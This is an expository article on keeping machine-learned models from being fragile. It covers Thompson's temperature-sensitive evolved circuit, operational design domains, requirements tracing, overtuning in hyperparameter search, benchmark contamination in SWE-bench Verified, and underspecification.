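# Requirements and development processes that keep machine-learned models from being fragile

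## What must be specified when a model learns its behaviour from data

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting adjustable numbers to data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Such a model can score well in the conditions under which its developers built and tested it, then fail when those conditions change, for example at another hospital, with another camera or on a colder day. Engineers call such a model fragile. To guard against fragility, developers have to state testable requirements. A functional requirement (some authors say "performance requirement") states what output the model must give, and how often or how accurately. A robustness requirement states the range of conditions over which the functional requirement must still hold. Developers can write a good functional requirement and meet it in full without noticing that they have no robustness requirement.

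### A circuit fitted to its own chip

This happened in a well-documented 1990s experiment that involved no neural network. Adrian Thompson, in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), let a search program design an electronic circuit on a real chip at the University of Sussex. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections depend on bits in an on-chip memory. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, holding its output at 5 volts for one and at 0 volts for the other. Thompson did not allow a clock or outside components to time the wave, either of which would have made the task easy. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the waves the circuit had to time.

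The search program was a genetic algorithm. It began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, loaded each one into the chip, and played ten half-second tones to the resulting circuit, five of each frequency in random order. An analogue integrator added up the output voltage over each tone. Writing i(t) for the integrator's reading after tone t, the score was proportional to

| k₁ · (sum of i(t) over the 1 kHz tones) − k₂ · (sum of i(t) over the 10 kHz tones) |

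so a string scored highly if its circuit gave very different average voltages for the two tones. Higher-scoring strings had more offspring in the next generation. The program mixed and mutated their bits, then measured again.

Even this simple score took some work to get right. An earlier version, which measured only whether the output was above or below the logic threshold, did not work. With k₁ and k₂ both equal to 1, small measurement effects gave a positive score to circuits that merely copied their input to their output, and the search got stuck on them. Thompson chose the two constants so that those circuits would score zero.

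The run took two to three weeks. After about 4,100 generations the output looked perfect on the oscilloscope, and it stayed that way until Thompson stopped at generation 5,000. He then tested the winning circuit by fixing cells at constant values, and found that only 32 of the 100 affected its performance. A few of those 32 had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them. He suspected that they influenced it through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring cells. The search had kept whatever physical effects raised the score, including effects that digital designers deliberately exclude.

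Those effects change with temperature. During the search, the chip's casing had stayed within about 5 °C of 31 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson put a 60-watt light bulb beside the chip and brought it to 43 °C, the output for the higher tone began to drop out briefly. When he opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening and the chip fell to 23.5 °C, the output for the lower tone began to jump. When he loaded the design into a different corner of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. The 1997 paper covers only that one chip, but *On Evolvable Hardware*, Gordon and Bentley's review of the field, reports that the design did not carry over to other FPGAs.

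The functional requirement here was a steady 5 volts for one tone and a steady 0 volts for the other, and the circuit met it. Nobody had stated the robustness requirement, which would have been something like doing this on any chip of this type, at any position on the chip, and at any casing temperature between two specified limits. Thompson was relaxed about the temperature result because the circuit had worked over the range it was exposed to during the search, and he thought no one could reasonably expect more of it. That is a fair defence of the circuit, and it shows that the fault was in the score, which left out the robustness requirement.

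The absolute value in the formula also left open which tone should produce the high voltage, but this omission did no harm. Thompson had made it on purpose, to give the search more ways to succeed, and at some point before generation 2,800 the best circuits swapped from one arrangement to the other. He had not meant to leave the choice of chip open, but the search program treated both omissions the same way.

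### Putting the conditions into the search

Thompson ends his paper by proposing a fix. He would take about ten FPGAs from separate manufacturing batches, run them at different temperatures and supply voltages, and score every candidate circuit on all of them. The chips could run in parallel, so the search would be no slower. Thompson and Layzell (2000) returned to the subject in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*. In their review, Gordon and Bentley credit the experiment to Thompson alone and write that he began by listing the factors that affected the original circuit: temperature, power supply, differences in fabrication, packaging, electronic surroundings, the load on the output, and position on the chip. He called the permitted ranges of these factors an operational envelope. He then evolved the final population from the first experiment further on five FPGAs held at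 the limits of the envelope.

A degree of robustness evolved in four cases out of five. The review does not quantify that robustness, so the result supports only the conclusion that the search could usually find circuits that coped better with the conditions once the score depended on them. The circuits were not guaranteed to work at points inside the envelope where no chip had been tested. Gordon and Bentley also note that a similar attempt by another researcher, who varied the input test cases instead of the physical surroundings, had failed to produce general solutions.

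A robustness requirement consists of an envelope and a threshold, which is the loss of performance that the developer will tolerate at the edge of the envelope. Without a threshold, no one can tell whether a model has met a requirement for "a level of robustness".

Safety engineers now call such a declared set of conditions an operational design domain, or ODD. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, gives the example of an automated driving system intended only for freeways, by day, in good weather. The car must then be able to detect when it has left this domain. It may use satellite positioning to identify the road, but it needs a camera to check for fog, and if a learned model interprets the camera image, the check will sometimes be wrong. Thompson's chips would have needed only a thermometer to check their operating conditions.

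### Why held-out data would not have revealed the fault

Thompson concluded that an evolving circuit can become too closely tailored to the conditions it evolved in. The nearest term in machine learning is overfitting, which means fitting a model so closely to particular data that it does worse on new data. The comparison is loose in one respect, since Thompson's program adjusted configuration bits using live measurements rather than numbers using a stored data set. But in both cases, a procedure adjusts many settings to raise a score that depends on a limited sample of the world.

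The standard precaution against overfitting is to divide the data into three sets. Developers fit the model on the training set, use the validation set to choose between candidate models or settings, and keep the test set aside to judge the final choice. If the model has overfitted by memorising quirks of the training data, it will score lower on the test set than on the training set. But a team that consults the validation set often enough can overfit to that too, a fault known as overtuning.

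A test set drawn from the same source as the training data measures only the kinds of variation that the source contains, so it would not have helped Thompson. If he had kept back a thousand tones and played them to the finished circuit on the same bench in the same week, the circuit would have passed. It would have passed with new frequencies too. He did try other frequencies, and the output stayed at a steady 5 volts for everything above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for everything below 1.6 kHz, which left a wide margin around the two tones in the task. These tests would not have revealed that the circuit generalised poorly across temperature.

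The National Academies describe several ways that current systems can encounter distribution shift, a mismatch between the data in training and the data in use. The training data may cover parts of the operational design domain (ODD) only thinly. Developers may have relied on simulation because dangerous events are too rare or too risky to record. Or the mix of cases may change. A learning procedure that minimises average error trades accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones, so the model makes more errors when the rare cases become common. The report's example is a medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital and then installed in a hospital that serves military veterans or rural communities.

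A model can also reach the right answer by relying on a pattern that holds only in the data at hand. One system for telling bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence of a bear. If the test photographs come from the same collection, the bears in them also tend to appear in snow, so the score stays high.

### The V-shaped process

Long before learned models, safety engineers developed a process to keep requirements from getting lost between the people who state them and the people who write the code. They draw it as a V. The left arm goes down from the requirements for the whole system to the design of its parts, with implementation at the bottom. The right arm goes back up through verification and validation, where engineers test the product at each level against the corresponding requirements on the left.

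Verification means checking that the product meets its requirements, and validation means checking that the requirements are the right ones for the purpose. Neither term refers to the validation set used in machine learning. Thompson's circuit would pass verification against the requirement he gave it, but it would fail validation for any customer who wanted to manufacture it.

*Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* (Banks and Ashmore, 2019) describes how requirements are traced in conventional safety software, based on DO-178C, a central standard for aircraft software. Engineers start from a system requirement, derive high-level requirements that specify what the software must do, and break those down into low-level requirements that specify how to implement it. These often contain formulae or fragments of near-code, so the programmer has almost nothing left to interpret.

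Detecting that an aircraft has landed is a simple case. The conventional solution is a switch on the undercarriage that moves when weight comes onto the wheels. A requirement to report landings leads to a lower-level requirement that names the switch signal, then to a line of code that reads the signal, and then to a test that closes the switch. An inspector can follow this short chain in either direction. If a line of code traces to no requirement, somebody has to explain why it is there.

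### Where the trace breaks

Banks and Ashmore work through the example of a fictional medium-sized drone that has to detect its own landings on unprepared ground, where a wheel switch is not feasible. Its designers instead choose a neural network that takes four readings (vertical acceleration, horizontal acceleration, height and airspeed) and classifies the drone as in the air, on approach, landing or landed. The high-level requirement is as easy to write as before, but there are no low-level requirements beneath it. No one can write the requirement for recognising a landing on wet grass, for example, and no line of code carries it out. An inspector who asks which part of the program makes that decision can only be shown the whole network.

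Developers use machine learning largely because they cannot specify the behaviour they want. Banks and Ashmore accept that if someone could specify it exactly, machine learning would arguably be the wrong tool for a safety application. They review five principles common to software safety standards and judge that, as of 2019, current practice adequately met two of them for learned models: identifying system-level safety requirements and matching confidence to risk. Practice fell short to some degree on the other three, because engineers could not be sure that the intent of a requirement survived its breakdown into detail, that the implementation satisfied it, or that they had found the hazardous behaviours the software itself might introduce.

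One proposal is to treat the training data as the low-level requirements and inspect it accordingly. It uses the properties that DO-178C requires of a written low-level requirement to derive nine properties for training data.

| Property of a written low-level requirement | Corresponding properties of the training data |
|---|---|
| Complies with the high-level requirement | Sufficient in amount and variety; covers abnormal as well as normal conditions |
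| Accurate and consistent | Correct in form and meaning; free of contradictions |
| Traceable | Relates to the intent of the high-level requirement |
| Algorithmically correct | Relates to that intent; free of bias; correct in form and meaning |
| Verifiable, conforms to standards, suits the target computer | The same three properties |

To cover abnormal conditions, the drone's developers include cases in which one sensor fails, such as an altimeter that reads 100 feet while the other sensors indicate a landing. They decide not to cover the simultaneous failure of three sensors and record that decision, so the robustness requirement has a stated limit. The check for contradictions shows that a very smooth landing in the wet may produce almost the same readings as level flight, because the laser altimeter picks up false reflections and the accelerometers register little. If two such records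 carry different labels, more data will not separate them, and the designers may have to add a sensor. Where data is sparse, say for some kinds of weather, it may be sensible to shrink the ODD by restricting where the drone flies until someone has collected more.

Banks and Ashmore wrote a position paper with an invented example, and they do not claim that their nine properties are sufficient. Inspecting the data is also not enough to establish how a learned model will behave, because its behaviour also depends on the learning algorithm and the structure of the network. An inspector can trace a requirement to a set of examples and confirm that the examples are good, but this does not show what the model will do with an input outside that set. In the conventional process, the code specifies how the software handles such inputs.

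The National Academies point out that a specification by examples is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible combination of camera image and laser scan. To rely on a model specified this way, engineers have to assume a kind of smoothness, meaning that for an input between two training examples, the model's output should lie between the right answers for those examples. Some learning algorithms do not meet this assumption, and "between" has only an informal meaning when the inputs are photographs.

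### Evidence about the process and evidence about the product

Before a safety-critical system goes into service, its developers commonly write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim in the case. Product evidence is measured behaviour, such as an error rate in fog, a braking distance or an output voltage at 43 °C. Process evidence is a record of who checked what, and in what order. It might show that a second team reviewed the labels, or that nobody opened the test set before the design was final.

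A complete trace from requirement to code is unusually strong process evidence because it accounts for each piece of the program. When the trace breaks, developers must rely more on product evidence, which mathematical proof can seldom provide. The National Academies note that existing methods can prove a network's resistance to some narrow classes of image tampering but do not scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on tests. Proof is more practical for a small network with few inputs. On RobustBench, a public benchmark for resistance to deliberate image manipulation, accuracy under attack had not risen much above 70% when the National Academies wrote.

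They suggest scenario-driven development to make the tests informative. The team first divides the system's operating domain into a catalogue of scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing or merging onto an expressway, each with its weather and traffic. For every scenario and every learned component, the designers then specify how much training data they need and along which dimensions it must vary. To set the amount, they run a small trial and plot accuracy against the quantity of data. They use the curve to estimate roughly how much data a given accuracy will require, and weigh that against the effort of catching the remaining errors elsewhere in the system. Accuracy targets differ between scenarios, because a mistake at a pedestrian crossing may do more harm than one on an empty road. During verification, the team measures the error rate in each scenario separately,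 so that good results on easy roads do not hide poor ones at the crossing.

Requirements can also cover the model's confidence in its output. If a component predicts where a pedestrian will go next and assigns a probability of 0.99 to a set of destinations, the true destination should fall in that set 99% of the time. A planner can use this probability, for instance by slowing down when it is low, and a tester can check it by counting how often the true destination falls in the set.

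These measurements are only as good as the test data, so process evidence is needed here too. The National Academies want the verification and validation team to be separate from the people who write the requirements and build the model, and to set its own data requirements and collect its own data. If the builders also chose the test cases, they would probably forget the same conditions in testing that they forgot in training. A 1% error rate measured by the builders is therefore weaker evidence than the same rate measured by an independent team, and readers need to know which team measured it.

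Inputs unlike anything in the training data, called out-of-distribution inputs, are the hardest to specify. The National Academies ask that each learned component have a detector that raises an alarm when one arrives, but note that the detector is hard to test. Once a team has collected examples of a new kind of input, it will naturally want to train on them, and then they are no longer new. The team can hold some examples back for the test, but the resulting error rate is informative only if future out-of-distribution inputs resemble those examples, which nobody can check before the system is in use.

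In 2025, the National Academies found that learned components fell short of safety-critical standards, because the statistical assumptions behind them discount rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions. They called for components that maintain a verified accuracy throughout their operating domain, and for adapting the V-shaped development process to machine learning. European aviation authorities have adopted a W-shaped variant. For assumptions that no test can check in advance, the National Academies recommended that several teams write the requirements independently, and treated good agreement between them as an important sign that the requirements are valid. This is sensible, but agreement counts for less when the teams share the same training and its blind spots. If several teams of digital designers had been asked in 1996 what Thompson's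 circuit might depend on, they would very likely all have assumed that cells with no wire between them could not affect each other.

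## Overtuning: when the search for good settings fits the validation data

Thompson's genetic algorithm found the 1,800 configuration bits, but Thompson picked the constants k₁ and k₂, the population of 50 and the number of tones. Every learning procedure has settings like these, called hyperparameters, which someone fixes before the fitting begins. Typical ones are the maximum depth of a decision tree and the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves a network's adjustable numbers. Developers seldom know good values in advance, so they try many combinations and keep the one that scores best on validation data.

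Decisions about preparing the data, such as how to fill in missing values or which variables to keep, count as hyperparameters too. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* that people who try several such options by hand and keep the best have tuned their model. Often they do not realise it, so they do not report the tuning or account for it when they evaluate the result.

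### How a lucky setting wins

Holdout validation sets aside one portion of the data, often a fifth, and scores every candidate setting on it. Five-fold cross-validation splits the data into five parts and fits the model five times for each setting, each time leaving out a different part and scoring the model on it, then averages the five scores. The average is less noisy than a single holdout score because every row is used once for scoring, but cross-validation takes about five times the computing. With either method, the setting with the best validation score so far is called the incumbent, and the search replaces it whenever a new trial scores better.

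Suppose a developer tries 100 settings, each of which gives a model with a true accuracy of 80%, and scores them on 500 examples. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best score will be near 84.5%. With 50,000 examples, it would be near 80.4%.

If the hundred settings are equally good, picking the luckiest only inflates the score. It does more harm when a worse setting outscores, by luck, a better one that the search had already found. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) formally define this fault in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*.

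### The measures and a worked example

Write V(t) for the validation error of the incumbent after t trials, and T(t) for the error that the same setting would make on new data from the same source. Researchers estimate T from a separate test set. Then:

overtuning(t) = T(t) − min{T(1), …, T(t)}

relative overtuning(t) = overtuning(t) ÷ (T(1) − min{T(1), …, T(t)})

meta-overfitting(t) = T(t) − V(t)

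Overtuning is the amount by which the current incumbent's test error exceeds that of the best incumbent the search has had. Relative overtuning divides this amount by the largest reduction in test error that any incumbent achieved over the starting setting. A value of 1 means that the current incumbent is no better than the starting setting, and a value above 1 means that it is worse. Meta-overfitting is the gap between the validation error and the test error of one incumbent.

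Take a search in which each of four trials produces a new incumbent:

| Step | Validation error | Test error | Overtuning | Relative overtuning | Meta-overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0 | undefined | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 1.25 | 0.07 |

The validation error falls at every step, so a developer who watches only that column sees steady progress. The test error is lowest at step two, where it is 0.04 below its starting value. At step three it is 0.02 above that low, which gives a relative overtuning of 0.5. At step four it is 0.05 above the low, so the chosen setting is worse than the starting one.

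Overtuning requires some meta-overfitting. If validation and test error were equal for every incumbent, overtuning would stay at zero, because a new incumbent never has a higher validation error than the old one and so could never have a higher test error. But meta-overfitting can occur without overtuning. A gap that is the same for every setting changes the reported score but not which setting is chosen. Even unequal gaps can leave the choice correct. Schneider and colleagues give the example of two incumbents with validation errors of 0.30 and 0.20 and test errors of 0.40 and 0.35. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.15, but the second setting has lower error on both measures, so the search was right to choose it.

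None of these measures shows which of two search procedures gives the better model. A developer who tries only one setting cannot overtune but may end with a test error of 0.35, while another who tries ten may overtune by 0.02 and still end with an error of 0.22.

### How often it happens

To find out how common overtuning is, Schneider and colleagues reanalysed published records of tuning runs from seven benchmark studies: FCNet, LCBench, PD1, WDTB, TabZilla, TabRepo and a study of reshuffled data splits by Nagler and colleagues. Each study recorded a validation score and a test score for every setting. The runs in this part of the analysis either chose settings at random or worked through a fixed grid in random order.

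About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning, and about 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1. About 10% had relative overtuning above 1, which Schneider and colleagues call severe.

These shares leave out runs in which tuning barely improved the test score. Relative overtuning is undefined when the best incumbent is no better than the first, as at step one in the table, and unstable when the improvement is tiny. Schneider and colleagues therefore dropped runs with an improvement below 0.001, on scales such as accuracy that run from 0 to 1. This excluded about 38.5% of all runs, so severe cases make up about 6% of all runs, plus an unknown number among those dropped. Some of the dropped runs must have started with the setting that was best on the test data, so any later replacement could only match it or do harm. The paper's abstract gives the 10% figure without stating that runs were dropped.

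The measure can also exaggerate overtuning. If tuning could have gained at most 0.002, a loss of 0.003 counts as severe, though few users would notice it. And because test sets are finite, chance differences between test scores will register as a little overtuning even where none exists.

The studies differed widely:

| Study | What the runs tuned | Settings tried per run | Overtuning |
|---|---|---|---|
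| FCNet | Small neural networks, 4 regression datasets | 62,208 | Almost none |
| LCBench | Neural networks, 35 classification datasets | 2,000 | Minimal |
| PD1 | Deep networks, 18 tasks | At least 1,300 | Minimal |
| WDTB | Trees and neural networks, 45 datasets | About 400 | Most marked for classification scored by accuracy |
| TabZilla | Many model types, 176 datasets | About 29 | More in neural networks than in boosted trees |
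| TabRepo | Many model types, 175 datasets | 30 or more | Over half of runs; severe in over 15% |
| Nagler and colleagues | Four model types, 10 datasets | 500 | Over half of runs; severe in over 15% |

*GeNeX* (2026), a paper on combining networks, argues that the risk of overtuning grows with the number of times a search uses the validation data, counting every saved checkpoint of every model. This is true when everything else stays the same, but the count is a poor warning sign without the size of the validation set. The FCNet runs used their validation data tens of thousands of times with almost no ill effect, while runs with 500 trials on small datasets often overtuned.

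### What raises and lowers the risk

Schneider and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 14,400 random searches run by Nagler and colleagues, who tested every combination of learning algorithm, scoring metric, dataset size and validation method. The searches were on yes-or-no classification problems, with 500, 1,000 or 5,000 rows available for tuning. In this model, the odds of any overtuning were about 47% lower with 5,000 rows than with 500. Compared with a single holdout split, five-fold cross-validation lowered the odds by about 25%, and repeating it five times with different splits lowered them by about 38%. The odds rose as a search went on, then levelled off.

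Flexible learners were more prone to overtuning. CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, had about five times the odds of overtuning that the elastic net had, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients. Compared with plain accuracy, two finer-grained metrics, log loss and ROC AUC, made overtuning more likely but smaller when it occurred. Log loss penalises confident mistakes, and ROC AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

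Random search was the baseline for these results. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the trials so far and uses it to choose the next one, which could make it exploit noise in the validation score more efficiently. Schneider and colleagues compared two Bayesian programs, HEBO and SMAC3, with random search over 250 trials. Both programs overtuned slightly more often than random search, but by substantially less. HEBO also finished slightly closer to the best test score among the settings it had tried.

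Remedies have had mixed results. One stopping rule ends the search when the largest plausible gain falls below the noise in the cross-validation score. It helped modestly, perhaps because the test used five-fold cross-validation and HEBO, a combination that already kept overtuning mild. Another remedy draws a fresh split of the data for each trial, so that no single lucky split can favor the same setting throughout the search. Across all runs, this made overtuning slightly worse. With a single holdout split and ROC AUC, however, it cut the odds of overtuning by about 23% and led to better settings, even though the gap between validation and test scores grew. Judging the remedy by that gap would therefore have led a developer to reject it.

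Lévesque found in 2018 that reserving extra data to choose among the finalists made the final models worse, because it left less data for tuning. Schneider and colleagues favour repeated cross-validation, particularly for small datasets. Five repeats of five folds need 25 fits for each setting instead of one. Their analysis was exploratory and this part of it used ten datasets, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than the percentages.

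### Getting an honest score after tuning

Even when a search finds the right setting, that setting's validation score is biased because it is the best of many. Sauer and colleagues warn that ordinary cross-validation no longer guarantees an unbiased assessment once it has guided the tuning. Nested resampling addresses this by running the whole search inside a second loop. The developer splits the data into, say, five parts, sets one aside, and runs the complete search on the other four, with its own inner cross-validation. The developer then refits the model on those four parts with the winning setting and scores it on the part set aside. The developer repeats this for each part and averages the five scores.

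In nested resampling, each outer score comes from data that had no influence on the choice being evaluated. This requires making every choice inside the loop, including informal ones about missing values. A search of 100 settings with five inner and five outer parts takes 2,500 fits, not counting refits. The five searches may also pick different settings, so the average score describes the tuning procedure more than any one finished model. Nested resampling does not prevent overtuning, but the outer score will reflect any resulting loss in performance.

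With enough data, a team can instead set aside a locked test set at the start, finish every choice, and score the final model on it once. This works only if somebody controls access to the set and logs each use. If the team changes the model because it dislikes the score, the test set becomes another validation set. In the strictest version, people outside the development team collect the test data.

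Academic practice is often less strict. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, note that widely used code for image and language benchmarks picks the best model on the same data used to compute the published score. They trained 36,000 models to measure the effect. In each run, they trained models with 30 randomly chosen settings, selected one by validation accuracy and another by test accuracy, and compared the two on the test set.

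Choosing settings on the test set inflated accuracy in all 40 combinations of model and benchmark. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the average inflation was between 0.08 and 0.18 percentage points. In 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs, both methods picked settings with the same test score, and these were almost always the same setting. On MRPC, a language task with about 4,000 examples, the inflation was between 1.0 and 1.6 points. The ranking of the models hardly changed on any benchmark, and the top model never changed. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers can defend the practice if they report it openly.

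That is reasonable for a leaderboard, where only the order matters. But a functional requirement usually sets an absolute figure, and a score inflated by 1.5 points could make a model appear to meet it when it doesn't. Fregonara and colleagues also studied only single random searches, mostly with 30 trials. They did not measure the inflation that builds up when many teams reuse the same test set for years.

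Competition organisers have tried to limit that build-up. Kaggle, the largest host of machine-learning contests, shows entrants their score on a public part of the test data and keeps a private part for the final ranking. It also limits how often they can submit and, to some extent, how precisely it reports scores, as *The Ladder* (2015) describes. In that paper, Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard that posts a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a statistically significant margin, so that small gains due to chance reveal nothing about the test data. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reported that this scheme still allows severe overfitting when the test sample is small.

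Hiding the test data is not enough if the organiser repeatedly reports scores on it. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) says these reports slowly leak information about the data and cites ARC Prize, which runs a contest in abstract puzzles. By 2024, its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged the risk.

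### Little overfitting in Kaggle contests

Some individual entrants have tuned their models to the public score. In a contest on data about the Higgs boson, one team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth on the private one. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) attributes a sharp peak in the team's public score to its semi-automatic adjustment of parameters to that score.

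Such cases are unusual. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores across 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In 33 of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the two scores rose together almost one for one. If entrants had been fitting the public data, their private scores would have stalled while their public scores kept rising.

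Roelofs and colleagues then looked at the top 10% of submissions, where the temptation to tune to the public scores is greatest. In two of the four largest accuracy contests, these submissions' public and private scores differed by about one percentage point, and in one of them the private scores were higher. A statistical test found more large gaps than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions, but with test sets this large even a trivial gap is statistically detectable.

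These results limit how much overtuning could have occurred. If no incumbent's validation and test errors differ by more than one point, a later incumbent can be at most two points worse in test error than an earlier one. This fits the reanalysis by Schneider and colleagues, where most of the overtuning occurred on small datasets. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) likewise reports little overfitting to validation data in its tuning experiments, but still uses a separate test split as a precaution.

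The contests that did show large gaps had other flaws. One drew its 4,000 test examples from only seven people, and another had a public test set of 90 examples. In a third, on detecting surfaces with a robot, the organisers had not split the data at random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that shifts between datasets may be a more pressing problem than reuse of a test set. For fragile systems such as Thompson's circuit, this matters more than the reassurance about tuning, because models with the same unbiased score on data from the same source can still behave differently in use.

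### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

A benchmark can also fail for reasons unrelated to tuning. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, measures how well language models repair real software. Its 500 problems come from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives the issue and the code from before the repair, and must change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI selected the 500 problems by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidates, and AI companies came to report their scores with most major releases.

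In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of cases. In 35.5% of the audited problems, only a particular implementation could pass the tests. For one problem, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, one problem describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three.

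The audited problems were those that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. That percentage amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If the rest are sound, a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge would score about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, close to that maximum.

Some models already knew details of the official solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not ask for, and in its written reasoning, the model mentioned the release in which the project had introduced it. To investigate, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the problems and their official solutions, and had it question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over up to 15 turns to see what they could reproduce. Another model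 checked that the questions had not revealed the answers. All three reproduced details of some official solutions. Given only a problem's identifier, Google's Gemini 3 Flash returned the exact text pattern that the official solution had changed, with line numbers.

Contamination, in which test problems or their answers enter the training data, also inflates scores, but it works differently from overtuning. A developer who overtunes learns about the validation data only through the scores used to choose settings. The noise in those scores comes from having too few examples, so adding examples reduces it. A contaminated model has trained on the answers themselves, and a large public benchmark can leak as completely as a small one. This can happen even if the developer trained a single model and never tuned it. Limiting submissions does not prevent contamination, and nested resampling would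 not detect it if every part of the data had leaked. Developers have to keep test problems out of the training data, in practice by writing new problems privately or filtering what the model trains on.

The audit shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how many points this added to any model's score. OpenAI does report evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen. The faulty tests made the effect worse, because a model that remembers the official repair can supply a function name that the problem description doesn't mention. Memory is one of the few ways left to gain points when a model is already close to the highest achievable score.

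The faulty tests are a separate, older failure. In terms of the V-shaped process, a solution could meet the stated requirement and still fail verification because the tests enforced unwritten requirements. Having three reviewers for every problem had not been enough to catch this.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor. The best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. Its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers most often chose "low-coverage tests" as the fault, meaning that the tests checked too little and an incomplete repair could pass.

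## Underspecification: equal test scores, different behaviour in use

Several models may reach the same score on a held-out test set and then behave differently in use, because the test does not cover the ways in which they differ.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this fault underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022, preprint 2020), a paper from Google. Let R(f) be the error rate of a model f on new data from the same source as the training data. A pipeline, their term for the full procedure that trains and validates a model, is underspecified if it could return many different models whose R(f) is practically as low as the best one's.

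*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), a shorter account for general readers, describes underspecification as a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. Most pipelines enforce only accuracy on held-out data. Arbitrary details, such as the order of the training examples, may determine whether the model also meets the other requirements.

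### A simple case: the first weeks of an epidemic

One of D'Amour and colleagues' examples uses the SIR model of an epidemic rather than a neural network. The model divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. Its two adjustable numbers are β, how many people an infected person infects per day while almost everyone is still susceptible, and D, how many days that person stays infectious. In the first weeks, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D.

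Suppose the records show growth at a rate of 0.2 a day. Two quite different diseases fit them:

| | Short infection | Long infection |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| D | 10 days | 20 days |
| Early growth rate, β − 1/D | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| People infected by each early case, βD | 3 | 5 |
| Share of population infected at the peak, 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD | 30% | 48% |

If the developer holds back some of the early records as a test set, both versions will predict them equally well. Which version a fitting program returns depends on where it starts its search. More records from the same weeks would hardly help, but the developer could tell which version is right by separately measuring how long patients stay infectious.

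### How it differs from overfitting and from mismatched data

A clean test set exposes overfitting, but an underspecified pipeline can produce models that do well on any amount of new data from the same source. The pipeline's weakness appears only when someone measures behaviour that the test score doesn't cover.

Mismatch between training and use is harder to separate from underspecification, because both lead to poor results in the field. For example, the system that told bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background relied on a shortcut feature, one that predicts the right answer in the available data for a reason that need not hold elsewhere. If using the snow raises the test score, every model the training procedure produces will tend to use it and will be fragile in the same way. The fault then lies in the data or the score. If the animal's shape alone would give an equally high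 score, the problem is underspecification, because the pipeline can return a model that relies on either shape or snow, and the developer cannot tell which from the score.

Retraining with the same pipeline helps to distinguish these cases. If every retrained model fails in the same way, the pipeline favours models with that fault. If only some fail, the pipeline doesn't determine the behaviour. Both can happen at once, with all the models doing badly under new conditions but some doing much worse than others.

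### The retraining experiments

D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification by training a set of models on the same data, with the same network design and settings, and varying only something that should not matter. This was usually the random seed, which determines the network's initial values and the order of the training examples. After confirming that the models scored almost equally on ordinary held-out data, they ran stress tests, which check whether a model keeps a required behaviour when one condition changes. If the models' scores on a stress test vary widely, the training pipeline does not determine the behaviour being tested.

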